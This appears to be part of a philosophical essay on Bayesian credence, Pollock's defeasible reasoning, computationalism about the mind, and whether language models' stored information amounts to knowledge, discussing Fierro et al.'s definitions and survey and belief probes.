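If the sensor reads H, we can cross out the third row. The other three rows add up to 0.55, and those in which the room is hot add up to 0.5, so Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, that the room is hot. The probability that the sensor is stuck also rises, from 0.1 to about 0.18, because a stuck sensor always reads H and a working one does not. If the sensor reads C, only one row is left and the probability that the room is cold is 1, which agrees with the result from epistemic logic.

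Bayesians require credences to be *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. A person's credences in a claim and in its denial, for instance, should add up to 1. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.91 that the room is hot and 0.2 that it is not. If she treats these as fair prices for bets, she will pay 91p for a bet that pays £1 if the room is hot and 20p for one that pays £1 if it is not. She will spend £1.11 and get back £1 whatever the temperature, losing 11p. A program that set its prices in this way would lose the same amount, so coherence is a standard for both.

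The sensor does not have a credence of 0.91, because it has only two readings and nothing in it stores the figure. A controller connected to the sensor would be a better candidate for having a credence if it stored the figure, updated it when new readings arrived and turned on a fan when the figure exceeded 0.9, because the number would then affect what the controller does. An objector may still say that the controller isn't confident of anything, perhaps because its use of the number is too limited to count as confidence.

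Probability theory has its own form of logical omniscience. The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, and the usual way of extending them to arithmetic requires a credence of 1 that 8,051 is 83 times 97. A sensible person who hasn't done the calculation might put it at 0.7. Halpern and Pucella show that impossible worlds can represent her credence, since we can give some probability to situations in which the laws of logic fail. But her credences in a claim and its denial then need not add up to 1. Unless we limit the impossible worlds she may consider, almost the only restriction left on a single credence is that it must lie between 0 and 1, so coherence loses most of its usefulness as a standard.

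Another objection is that the answer depends on the *prior*, the probability we started with. If the room is hot only a tenth of the time, a reading of H should give us a credence of about 0.53 that it is hot. If it is hot nine-tenths of the time, the figure is about 0.99. Bayes' rule specifies how to get from a prior to a new credence but not where the prior should come from.

We might treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but then the probabilities depend on how we divide them. "Hot" gets a half if the only alternative is "cold", but a third if we add "mild". A sensible engineer would instead look up how often the room has been hot in the past, but she would still need a reason to think that the past is a guide to today.

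Many Bayesians reply that the prior matters less as evidence accumulates. This is true if we have several sensors that stick independently of one another. After three of them read H, someone who began with a credence of 0.1 that the room is hot should raise it to about 0.99, and someone who began with 0.9 should be almost certain. But it is not true if we keep reading the same sensor. If that sensor is permanently stuck, it will read H a thousand times in a row, so the last 999 readings add nothing and the two people will go on disagreeing.

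The source of priors is a problem for people as well as machines. A machine's starting point may come from its designers or training data, and ours comes from evolution and upbringing. We don't think our starting assumptions belong to evolution, which counts against the objection that a machine's prior really belongs to its designer.

### A design for a reasoner

The philosopher John Pollock thought that a reasoner had to start with more than probabilities. *OSCAR* describes a program he wrote to implement his theory of knowledge. He treated epistemology partly as the task of designing an agent that can form reasonable beliefs while ignorant of nearly everything. For example, a person can choose a kitten to adopt while knowing nothing about most of the world's kittens.

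Such an agent can't rely only on conclusions that its evidence guarantees. Suppose you compare your watch with the clock on a tower. When you look at the watch, you are no longer looking at the tower, so you have to assume that the clock hasn't suddenly changed. Pollock argued that people and machines need some built-in rules of inference of this sort, such as believing that things are as they look and mostly stay as they were. Without them, an agent could not learn any probabilities. This partly answers the question about priors, though someone can still ask why these are the right rules to start with.

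Conclusions reached in this way are *defeasible*, meaning that further information can make it reasonable to give them up. Pollock distinguished two ways this can happen. Suppose an object looks red to you, but a reliable colleague tells you that it isn't. You then have a *rebutting defeater*, which is a reason to believe the opposite. If you learn instead that a red light is shining on the object, you have an *undercutting defeater*. You have no reason to think the object isn't red, but its looking red no longer supports the conclusion that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces this kind of example to Roderick Chisholm, whose idea Pollock developed.

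The same distinction applies to the sensor. A reading of H is a reason to believe that the room is hot. If someone comes out of the room shivering, that is a rebutting defeater, while an engineer's report that the sensor is stuck is an undercutting one. On the Bayesian calculation, the engineer's report lowers the probability that the room is hot from 0.91 to 0.5, its value before the reading. If we then discover that she examined the wrong sensor, we can rely on the reading again.

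OSCAR keeps track of these relations in a network of arguments. In simple cases, a conclusion stands if at least one argument for it stands, and an argument falls if another argument that stands defeats one of its steps. When two reasons conflict, the stronger one wins. If one reliable person says that it is raining and an equally reliable person says that it isn't, both arguments fall and the program should withhold judgement.

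This also explains why a high probability is not always enough for belief. Imagine a fair lottery with a million tickets, one of which will win. You could argue that your ticket will lose, because its chance of winning is one in a million. But the same argument applies equally well to every other ticket, and they can't all lose. Pollock concluded that you should not believe outright that any given ticket will lose, though you can believe that it is very unlikely to win. By the same reasoning, a machine that turned every credence above 0.99 into a belief would end up with contradictory beliefs.

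Suppose you know about a lottery only from a newspaper report. Together, the arguments that each ticket will lose imply that no ticket will win, which suggests that the report is wrong. Obviously you should go on believing the report. Pollock found that the rules he had proposed in 1986 could not handle this case, and he replaced them in 1995. He would not have found the mistake if he had only said that people should "weigh the evidence".

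But Pollock decided it was a mistake because the result seemed wrong to him. He regarded agreement with our clear intuitions as the ultimate test of such rules, so people supply the standard by which he judges the machine. The objection from anthropocentrism has some force here, since a reasoner unlike us might reason well in ways we find strange. But it would be hard to do without intuitions altogether, because we have to start from some cases in which we can recognise good reasoning.

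### Whether rules of reasoning belong to psychology

All these theories are about how one *ought* to reason, or what one is entitled to conclude. In 1969, W. V. Quine proposed that philosophers should give up trying to provide foundations for knowledge and "settle for psychology". They would use scientific methods to study how people get from sensory stimulation to beliefs about the world. If epistemology were only this, we could study a language model the same way, by finding out how it gets from input to output.

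Jaegwon Kim objected that this changes the subject. In *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?* (1988), he took his model of epistemology from Descartes, who wanted to find the criteria by which we should accept or reject beliefs, and then to determine what we know according to those criteria. A psychologist can discover that people in a room with red lighting tend to believe that a white vase is red, and what they do when someone tells them about the lighting. But Kim would say that her results don't establish whether they were justified in their belief before they were told, or whether they ought to give it up afterwards. He argued that without the idea of justification we lose the idea of knowledge as well.

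Kim also argued that we can't ascribe beliefs without a standard of rationality. If someone puts on a coat before entering a room, we infer that she believes it is cold there. But unless we assume that her actions make some sense given her beliefs and desires, she might just as well believe that it is hot and that coats cool people down, or believe nothing relevant at all. This resembles Dennett's view of how we interpret a chess computer. If Kim is right, we could not work out what a language model believes from a complete causal description of it alone, or what a person believes from such a description of her brain.

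Quine did not think his proposal abolished norms. Hookway writes in *Naturalism and Rationality* that Quine and Larry Laudan took norms of reasoning to be about means to ends. We can use science to find out which methods work. For example, if you want true beliefs about the colours of things, you should take the lighting into account, much as you should use steel of a certain thickness if you want a bridge to stay up.

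The instrumental view covers many norms, but it takes the ends for granted. Suppose we can adjust a smoke alarm so that it misses fewer fires but goes off more often when someone makes toast. Engineers can measure both kinds of error, but their measurements don't settle how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing a fire. A person deciding what to believe faces a similar choice between missing truths and accepting falsehoods, and Hookway asks whether the instrumental view can account for how we evaluate ends as well as means.

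Pollock's work suggests a different answer to Kim, that norms can be *procedures*. "Don't conclude that something is red from the way it looks if you know that the light is red" is advice, but a program such as OSCAR can also carry it out as a rule. Pollock thought that people too have a rich set of built-in inferences and defeaters, and that philosophers should try to spell them out. This would make the study of norms partly a study of how people actually reason, as Quine wanted, but it would not reduce norms to a record of whatever people conclude. Someone who is tired may forget about the red light, and we can say she has made a mistake because she failed to follow a procedure she normally uses.

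The difficulty is that bad reasoners also follow procedures. A program that always believed the last person who spoke to it would follow its rule perfectly, but its beliefs would not be justified. Pollock can exclude this program because he expects built-in rules to be reliable in the circumstances where an agent operates. But then reliability largely distinguishes good procedures from bad ones, which is close to Quine's view that norms are means to true belief. Kim could still ask why a reasoner ought to care about reliability, and describing her procedures in more detail would not answer him.

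With Pollock's approach, we can ask whether a machine's conclusions are justified without first deciding whether it is conscious or alive. We would look at how it reaches them and whether it gives them up when it should. A follower of Sellars would also require a knower to be answerable to other people for what it claims.

Pollock could point to the defeaters he had written into OSCAR, but any defeaters in a language model come from training and are harder to find. Researchers could look for one by telling a model that a vase looks red, asking which of several boxes the vase belongs in, and then mentioning that the light is red. A model with the right procedure would withdraw both its claim about the colour and its answer about the box. It would return to both if it were then told that the light had been off.

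## The claim that human thinking is itself computation

Computationalists make a claim about what actually happens when someone plans a route or solves a puzzle. This is riskier than a theory of how people ought to reason, which can be right even if nobody reasons that way.

### Symbols as the material of thought

Newell and Simon (1975) gave an unusually exact version of the claim in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a *physical symbol system* as a machine that stores physical patterns, called symbols, joins them into expressions, and creates, copies, changes and deletes those expressions.

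The symbols must also affect what the system does. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. For instance, a satellite navigation device can use its entry for a bridge to plan a different route when the bridge is closed. The system can *interpret* an expression if it designates a process the system can carry out, as when the device follows a stored instruction to avoid toll roads.

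Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, when we analyse it, to be a symbol system. Since people have general intelligence, the hypothesis implies that they are symbol systems.

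Newell and Simon insisted that this was an empirical hypothesis that could be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which doctors use to decide what sort of cause to look for, even though many diseases have other causes. Their evidence that symbols are sufficient came from programs that solved puzzles and played chess. The evidence that symbols are necessary came mainly from psychology, where researchers asked people to think aloud while solving problems and then wrote programs that went through similar steps. Many of the ideas behind the General Problem Solver, an early AI program, came from recordings of these sessions.

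People can describe some of the steps they take in a logic puzzle, but hardly anyone can describe how they recognise a face. The recordings therefore support the hypothesis best for slow, deliberate reasoning. Newell and Simon also cited as support the lack of a rival theory specific enough to explain intelligent behaviour. This was reasonable in 1975, but it has much less force now that language models exist, whose developers do not supply symbols for bridges or rules for using those symbols.

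A defender could reply that language models run on digital computers, which are symbol systems. But the symbols that the computer manipulates designate numbers in the network, and finding out whether anything in the network designates a bridge takes further research. We could instead count any signal as a symbol, but that would make the hypothesis safer only by making it much weaker. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, quoted in *Physical symbol system*, point out that the sufficiency of symbols is then "a given, unless one is a dualist" or some other sort of mystic.

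### What a computation does and how it does it

Two machines can do the same calculation in different ways, so the claim that a person and a machine perform "the same" computation can mean more than one thing. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a machine that processes information, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The first level covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register uses addition because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the bill, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. The second level covers how the machine represents numbers and what procedure, or *algorithm*, it uses. The cash register might use decimal numbers, adding the units first and carrying the tens. The third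 level is the physical device, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same. A child may use the cash register's algorithm with a pencil instead of wires and transistors.

Knowing what a system computes does not tell us which algorithm it uses. Marr and Tomaso Poggio discovered this when they studied how people see depth, which requires the brain to match points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's. They devised two algorithms for this task, and experiments on human vision convinced them that the brain does not use the first but uses something roughly like the second. Such experiments can help identify the algorithm because algorithms that give the same answers in easy cases often fail in different ways in harder ones.

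Computationalism could therefore be true of people at the first level, and we would still know little about how they think. If we know only that a shopper and a cash register arrive at the same total, we do not know whether the shopper added the prices or remembered the total from last week.

### Predicting a total from a single number

Bayesian cognitive scientists mostly work at Marr's first level. They work out the best answer to a problem, given what a person could know, then check whether people give it. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, did this for questions such as how much a film will earn in total if it has earned $40 million so far.

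Call the amount so far *t* and the final total *T*. Bayes' rule gives

P(T | t) ∝ P(t | T) × P(T),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, P(T), reflects how common totals of each size are. P(t | T) is the chance of finding the film at *t* if its total will be *T*. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that we are equally likely to hear about a film at any point on the way to its total, so this chance is 1/T for any *t* up to *T*, and zero beyond that.

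Most films earn modest amounts and a few earn fortunes. A *power law* describes this pattern well, with P(T), the probability that a film earns a total of T, proportional to T^−γ for some number γ. Multiplying by 1/T makes the probability of each total proportional to T^−(γ+1), for totals of at least *t*, the amount earned so far. The chance that the total will exceed *x* is then (t/x)^γ. On this approach, the best guess is the figure that the total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, so we set (t/x)^γ equal to ½ and get x = 2^(1/γ) × t. If γ is about 1.7, this is roughly one and a half times *t*, so a film that has earned $40 million should end up with about $60 million.

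The same rule would be absurd for life spans, because it implies that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather at 112. Life spans have a different prior, so Bayes' rule gives a different pattern of predictions.

| What we are predicting | Shape of the prior | Best guess | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life spans, film running times | Bell curve | Near the average at first, then a little more than the figure so far | A man of 18 will live to about 75 |
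| Film takings, lengths of poems | Power law | The figure so far, multiplied by a constant | $6 million becomes about $9 million |
| Terms in the US House of Representatives, pharaohs' reigns | Erlang distribution, which rises to a peak and then tails off | The figure so far, plus a constant | 11 years becomes about 17½ for a pharaoh |

Griffiths and Tenenbaum put such questions to two groups of undergraduates, of 208 and 142 students. Each student made one prediction about each of five topics, based on a starting value chosen at random from a set of five. For example, a student might read that a friend had quoted line 5 of a poem, and have to guess the poem's length. The researchers asked for intuitions rather than complicated calculations. They compared the median answers with predictions calculated from real data, including the box-office takings of 5,302 films.

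The researchers could not distinguish the students' median answers from the Bayesian predictions for life spans, film takings and running times, the lengths of poems or representatives' terms. The answers were also close to the predictions for cake baking times, which follow no simple pattern. The researchers had to drop a question about the length of a marriage because 52 per cent of the students said it would last forever.

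The students overestimated how long pharaohs ruled. When 35 other undergraduates were asked how long a typical reign lasted, their median answer was 30 years, which was too high. A Bayesian who started with that belief would add about 12 years to the time a pharaoh had already ruled, instead of the correct six or so, and the students' answers closely matched this. They seem to have made sensible predictions from a mistaken belief about how long reigns lasted.

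Each student gave only one answer on each topic, so the agreement with the Bayesian model might appear only when the students' answers are combined. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed in 2008 that this was possible. They simulated people who each remember as few as two relevant cases, such as the ages at which two relatives died, and answer from those. The combined answers of many simulated people matched the students' even better than the Bayesian model did.

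Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, devised an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. It uses each person's answer to set her next question on the same topic. Suppose you say a man of 40 will live to 80. The next question gives an age chosen at random between 0 and 80. If you answer 72, the one after that gives an age between 0 and 72, and so on. Griffiths and Kalish had proved that someone who picks her answers at random, with the probabilities Bayes' rule gives them, will eventually give answers that match her prior, whatever the first question was. The model with two remembered cases predicts a very different result.

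The answers supported the Bayesian model and contradicted the simpler one. This is good evidence that individuals know more about such quantities than they could learn from a couple of examples, though an independent test would be more convincing because Griffiths helped to develop the Bayesian model. The answers are weaker evidence about the algorithm, because someone who had stored a few hundred examples and drew on the ones that fitted the question might give similar answers without doing anything like the calculation above.

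### Why exact calculation is too slow

The film problem has one unknown quantity, but many everyday judgements have dozens. A doctor might consider 30 symptoms and diseases, each of which a patient either has or does not. There are 2^30 possible combinations, so a full table of their probabilities would have about a billion entries. With ten more symptoms, it would have over a trillion.

The doctor does not need the full table if most of the items are directly connected to only a few others. She might know how likely a cough is with flu and ignore any direct link between coughs and broken ankles. This saves much memory, but computing the probability of a disease from such a network can still take impractically long. Computer scientists have proved that exact Bayesian inference is *NP-hard* in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found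 a method that is always fast. Most experts think no such method exists.

The brain may therefore have to approximate, as people often say, but approximating does not remove the difficulty in general, because guaranteeing an answer within a fixed margin of the right one is also NP-hard. Some approximations are fast on particular kinds of problem, and people may mostly face problems of those kinds. So anyone who thinks the brain performs approximate Bayesian inference has to say which approximation it uses and when that approximation works. Otherwise, "approximately Bayesian" could cover almost any procedure that gives decent answers.

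Newell and Simon had already made limited resources central to their theory. A chess player can recognise checkmate, but neither people nor computers can produce a guaranteed winning line from the opening position. Both have to generate possible moves and judge them by rough signs of success. For Newell and Simon, intelligence in a system with limited resources consists in choosing wisely what to do next.

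*Resource-rational* models develop this idea with the mathematics of decision-making. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as using strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources. A strategy that sometimes gives wrong answers can be rational in this sense if a more accurate one would take too much time or effort.

Suppose a shopper with a £50 note wants to know whether she can afford what is in her basket. She could add the exact prices in two minutes, or round each price to the nearest pound and get within £2 of the true total in 15 seconds. If the rounded total is £31, the exact sum would not change what she does, so rounding is the better strategy. Her estimate may be wrong by £1.40, which the model explains as a result of using that strategy. If the rounded total is £49, the true total could be more than £50, so she has a reason to add the prices exactly.

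Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue in *Resource-rational analysis* that such models can reconcile people's most impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. This makes computationalism more plausible, because a computer with limited time makes systematic errors too. But we could explain almost any mistake by saying that avoiding it would have taken too much effort. To test the explanation, we need to measure the effort separately or change the stakes. If the shopper keeps rounding when there is a large prize for the exact total and plenty of time to find it, saving effort is no longer a good explanation.

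### Whether Bayesian models fit too easily

Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, object that researchers adjust Bayesian models after the fact, and that a probabilistic model is not necessarily optimal or rational. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a similar complaint in 2012, arguing that researchers have so much freedom to choose priors and other assumptions that they can make a model fit after seeing the results, and that non-Bayesian explanations often fit equally well.

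The film experiment is a useful test of this complaint because it includes both good and bad cases. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took most of their priors from public records, so they could not adjust them to fit the students' answers. They changed the prior for the pharaohs, but got the new one by asking different students. For waiting on hold, they fitted a prior to the students' own answers to estimate what the students believed about waiting times. This is legitimate if people are already known to reason this way, but the good fit cannot also show that they do.

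Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected in 2011 that many Bayesian models include too little detail about the processes and representations in a person's mind. In their view, we can learn something about the environment by showing that behaviour suits it, but perhaps not much about how people think.

Defenders can reply that a flexible framework can still produce specific models, which experiments can refute one at a time. They can also say that they are deliberately working at Marr's first level and leaving the algorithm for later. Both replies are fair, but the second means that a successful Bayesian model does not by itself support the claim that thinking *is* Bayesian computation. *Resource-rational analysis* makes the general point that infinitely many mechanisms could generate any given observation.

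### Obeying a law and following a rule

Some critics think that looking for the right algorithm is a mistake because people do not follow rules at all. Turing (1950) called this "the argument from informality of behaviour". In his example, we have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but the rule does not cover a fault that turns on both at once. Stopping may be safest, but it could cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules to cover every eventuality.

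He denied that this makes people different from machines. The argument he rejected is that anyone who lived by a complete set of rules would be a machine, that people have no such rules, and that people are therefore not machines. This is like arguing that dogs are not animals because cats are animals and dogs are not cats.

Turing thought that people who find the argument persuasive may be confusing *rules of conduct*, such as "Stop if you see red lights", with *laws of behaviour*, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". We can consciously choose to follow a rule of conduct, but a law of behaviour applies to our bodies whether or not we know about it. Turing accepted that something governed entirely by laws of behaviour would be a machine of some sort, but he argued that failing to find such laws doesn't show that people have none. He had written a small program, using 1,000 units of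 storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another. He defied anyone to predict the next reply from the earlier ones, although simple rules determined them all.

Turing's answer defeats the argument from informality, but it does not establish computationalism. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus distinguished between describing a system's behaviour formally and using that description to reproduce it. Astronomers describe the paths of the planets with differential equations, but the planets do not solve equations to move. Similarly, a law of human behaviour could be entirely accurate without anyone's brain using it to work out what to do.

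Unlike a planet, a pocket calculator multiplying 12 by 15 has physical states that stand for those numbers, and it goes through steps that correspond to steps in the calculation. If we changed the state that stands for 15 so that it stood for 16, the answer would change to 192. To show that a student computes a film's total from a prior, we would have to find something comparable in her. Floridi and Nobre complain that neuroscientists sometimes skip this and treat brain activity that tracks a quantity in a model as if the brain were running the model.

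The distinction also affects Turing's reply to another objection, that the nervous system varies continuously while a digital computer moves between separate states. He imagined asking for the value of π from a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities and is slightly inaccurate. A digital computer could imitate it by choosing at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities. This works in a Turing test because the judge sees only the answers. But the digital computer would be picking from a list while the analyser calculated, so matching the answers would not show that the two did the same thing.

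In *Rescuing Mind from the Machines*, Carchidi defends a more recent relative of the argument from informality. Descartes claimed in 1637 that a machine might utter words when acted on, but could never arrange them into suitable replies to whatever people said. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, Carchidi argues that people can produce an unlimited range of new sentences, that their surroundings do not dictate what they say, and that what they say still suits the occasion. He concludes that human speech is neither determined nor random, which seems to put it beyond computation.

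Someone caught in the rain may swear, laugh or start talking about Portugal, so the rain alone does not determine what she says. But the rain, her memories, her mood and everything else about her brain at that moment might together determine it. Carchidi replies that physical causes could explain how she combines words but not what she means by them. That is a serious objection to physical explanations of meaning, but it needs a separate argument. The variety of what people say does not support it, since Turing's program also gave replies that nobody could predict.

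### Whether a wall can run a program

The opposite worry is that computation is so common that computationalism is uninformative. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Searle made a similar point about the wall behind him. He thought some pattern in the movements of its molecules must have the same structure as the word-processing program WordStar, so the wall was running WordStar by the usual definition of computation.

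A cup of tea cools from 80 degrees to 70 and then to 60, and a traffic light goes from red to green to amber. If we label the three temperatures "red", "green" and "amber", the tea appears to go through the traffic light's program. With different labels, it would match any other sequence of three different states. If computation involves only this, then brains compute, but so does the tea, which nobody would conclude is thinking.

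Chalmers replied that whether a system carries out a computation depends on what *would* happen in other circumstances, as well as what does happen. A traffic light, for example, might change early if a pedestrian pressed the button. We labelled the tea's temperatures to fit one sequence of events, and nothing in the cup corresponds to pressing the button. For more complicated programs, Chalmers also required that separate parts of the system correspond to separate parts of the computation and affect each other as the computation specifies. A wall is very unlikely to meet these conditions for WordStar.

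This seems a good answer to the claim that everything computes everything. It still allows everything to compute *something*, since a rock can carry out a trivial computation with only one state. Chalmers could accept that, because computationalists think that only particular, complicated computations make a mind. But they then have to specify which ones, which takes more than the claim that the brain computes.

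### Gödel's theorem

J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, used Kurt Gödel's theorem about formal systems to try to prove that no computation could be equivalent to a human mind. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. Gödel showed that if such a system is consistent and can express enough arithmetic, there is a sentence that it can neither prove nor disprove. The sentence means, in effect, "This system cannot prove this sentence," so it is true if the system is consistent.

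Lucas argued that we can see that the sentence is true, although the system cannot prove it. Suppose someone claims that a certain machine is equivalent to your mind. The machine's theorems form a system of this kind, so you can find its Gödel sentence and recognise that it is true, although the machine cannot prove it. You can do this for any machine, so Lucas concluded that your mind is not a machine.

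The argument is weak because you can see only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that as well. To know that the sentence is true, you would have to know that the system is consistent. You might have good reasons to think so for a simple system, but the system that supposedly matches your mind would be enormously complicated, and you might not even recognise it as a description of yourself. You also can't assume that it is consistent just because it describes your mind, since most people have believed contradictory things at some time.

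Mathematicians have been wrong about methods they regarded as beyond doubt, though Penrose thought they could at least be sure that these were sound. Gottlob Frege published axioms for arithmetic that he thought were secure, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

Turing had anticipated part of this reply. He discussed his own result that any digital computer will answer some yes-or-no questions about computers wrongly or not at all. He observed that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limitation. Someone who finds a question that a machine cannot answer correctly has beaten only that machine, and another machine might answer it correctly. So for any given machine there might be people who are cleverer, and other machines cleverer than those people.

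### Experience, skill and the word "computation"

If these replies are right, the attempts to refute computationalism outright fail, but its defenders still have to decide how much of the mind it is meant to explain. The Bayesian model of waiting on hold predicts how much longer people expect to wait, but it leaves out what it is like to be bored and annoyed. A computationalist can say that her theory is only about reasoning. This is a sensible restriction, but it makes it harder for her to claim that a person is nothing more than a computer.

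Skill is harder to set aside because it is part of how people know things. Dreyfus thought that experts are not usually following a beginner's rules very quickly. A learner may change gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number, while an experienced driver changes gear when it feels right. If we ask her for her rule, she may invent one that she does not use. This was a strong objection to programs made up of explicit rules, but it has less force against neural networks, which learn from examples.

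But a computationalist who uses neural networks to answer Dreyfus has changed what she means by computation. Newell and Simon claimed that thinking consists of processes that build and change symbolic expressions, which evidence about people could disprove. If "computation" also includes any network of adjustable connections, much less evidence could contradict the claim. If it includes anything a computer can simulate, calling thought a computation does not distinguish it from the weather, which computers can also simulate.

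She can avoid this by making narrower claims. For example, she could say, as Marr and Poggio did, that people see depth by using a particular algorithm, and predict which images should confuse people. Her evidence would support that claim, but she would need different evidence to say how people remember that Paris is in France.

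## Whether what a language model stores and uses amounts to knowledge

Something in a language model lets it answer that Paris is in France. People who accept this can still disagree about whether the model knows it. Their disagreement is partly about facts, because some definitions of knowledge include conditions that researchers can check by asking the model more questions or examining the network.

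Researchers have often set a low standard for saying that a language model knows a fact. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that many studies only require the model to fill in a blank correctly, as in "The capital of Germany is". A correct answer to one wording is enough, so a model that wrote "Berlin" there would pass even if it wrote "Hamburg" after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophers and worked out what each would require of a language model.

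### Five definitions and one platypus

As an example, they asked Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, whether platypuses are mammals, and it correctly answered that they are. Whether it knew this depends on the definition of knowledge.

| Definition | What it requires besides truth | Test | Result for the platypus |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, after Crispin Sartwell | High confidence in the claim and in everything that follows from it, and no belief that contradicts it | Ask about the consequences | Failed |
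| Justified true belief | High confidence and a justification | Ask for reasons and check them, or trace the answer to training text that states the fact | Passed |
| Knowledge as basic, after Timothy Williamson | No list of conditions, since knowledge does not break down into belief and other parts | Look for a store of known facts in the network | Not tried |
| Virtue, after Linda Zagzebski | A belief that comes from aiming at the truth | Show that the model relies on sources it can recognise as reliable | Not tried |
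| Prediction, after J. L. Austin | A belief that leads to mostly correct predictions about related matters | Ask a sample of relevant questions | Passed |

Llama 3 failed Sartwell's test because it wrote, in separate exchanges, that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Together, these statements imply that platypuses are not mammals. The verdict seems harsh, since people also say that mammals don't lay eggs, much as they say that birds fly, without meaning that there are no exceptions. When Fierro and colleagues asked the model to explain its answer step by step, it wrote that platypuses belong to a group of mammals that do lay eggs.

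A more serious problem is that this definition requires confidence in *everything* that follows from a claim. This is the logical omniscience of epistemic logic again, which no person has either. Austin's definition is less strict, because it covers only relevant consequences and allows some mistakes. Llama 3 passed because it answered most of the related questions correctly, and because the rule that mammals do not lay eggs is nearly always right. But someone has to decide which consequences are relevant, and a child doing a quiz would choose different ones from a vet treating a platypus.

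Fierro and colleagues accept the model's step-by-step explanation as a justification once someone has checked the steps. The explanation contained a definition of a mammal, the facts that platypuses have fur and produce milk, and the correct conclusion that they are mammals. However, the model had already given the right answer in another exchange without writing any reasons, so the explanation may have played no part in producing the answer. People also make up reasons for a belief after forming it, and we don't usually count those reasons as its justification.

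Zagzebski's definition is harder to test. If a user pasted a page of a zoology textbook into the conversation, researchers would have to show that the model's answer came from the page and not from training. If the answer did come from training, they would have to trace it to particular texts and show that the model can tell those texts from unreliable ones. Fierro and colleagues also require that *only* truthfulness motivates the belief. A student who learned about platypuses to pass an exam might not meet that requirement, and it is unclear what the requirement would mean for a system that may have no aims of its own.

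Williamson's view offers even less to test. Fierro and colleagues interpret it as requiring some store of known facts inside the model, and in 2024 they knew of no one who had found one. If we counted everything the model outputs as part of that store, the model would also "know" the false statements it outputs.

### What philosophers and computer scientists prefer

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about half called themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The respondents imagined that a scientist had established that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements about what it takes to know this from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, 1 and 2 count as disagreeing, and 4 and 5 as agreeing.

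| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The philosophers preferred the virtue account of knowledge, which is one of the hardest to test on a machine. They mostly rejected the prediction account, which is closest to how engineers evaluate models. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their statement of the prediction account put people off by suggesting that all knowledge must serve some goal.

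The two groups also disagreed about language models. Among the philosophers, 11 per cent said that the models have knowledge now and 54 per cent said that they do not. Among the computer scientists, 34 per cent said yes and 31 per cent said no. More people in both groups said that language models could have knowledge in theory: 24 per cent of philosophers and 55 per cent of computer scientists. Few people in either group denied that non-human entities can know things, but some of them may have been thinking of animals.

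These numbers are rough. The respondents were volunteers from mailing lists and the researchers' own contacts, and only about 38 were computer scientists, so each of them accounts for nearly three percentage points. The survey's description of knowledge as true belief also left out the requirement about consequences, so people who agreed with it may not have accepted the version that Llama 3 failed. The models have changed a great deal since 2024. The survey is better evidence of how differently experts use "know" than of what any model knows.

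### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Most of these definitions require belief, which Fierro and colleagues treat as high confidence in a claim compared with its alternatives. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, want to find something more like a belief inside the network. We can learn whether a person thinks rain or snow is more likely tomorrow by offering her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar and may have no desire for it. But researchers can read and change every number in the network and run it again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a brain.

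Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. Each comes in degrees.

- **Accuracy.** The state is mostly right about settled matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It fits together logically. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it shouldn't change when someone rewords the sentence.
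- **Uniformity.** Researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or plants.
- **Use.** The model uses it, as one would use a belief, to work out what to write.

Researchers look for such a state by running true and false statements through the model and recording its *activations*, the numbers its units produce. They then train a separate program, called a *probe*, to tell the true statements from the false ones using only those numbers. This is like guessing from a brain scan whether someone believes the sentence she is reading. Researchers often find a "truth direction" this way, with the activations for true statements lying further along it than those for false ones.

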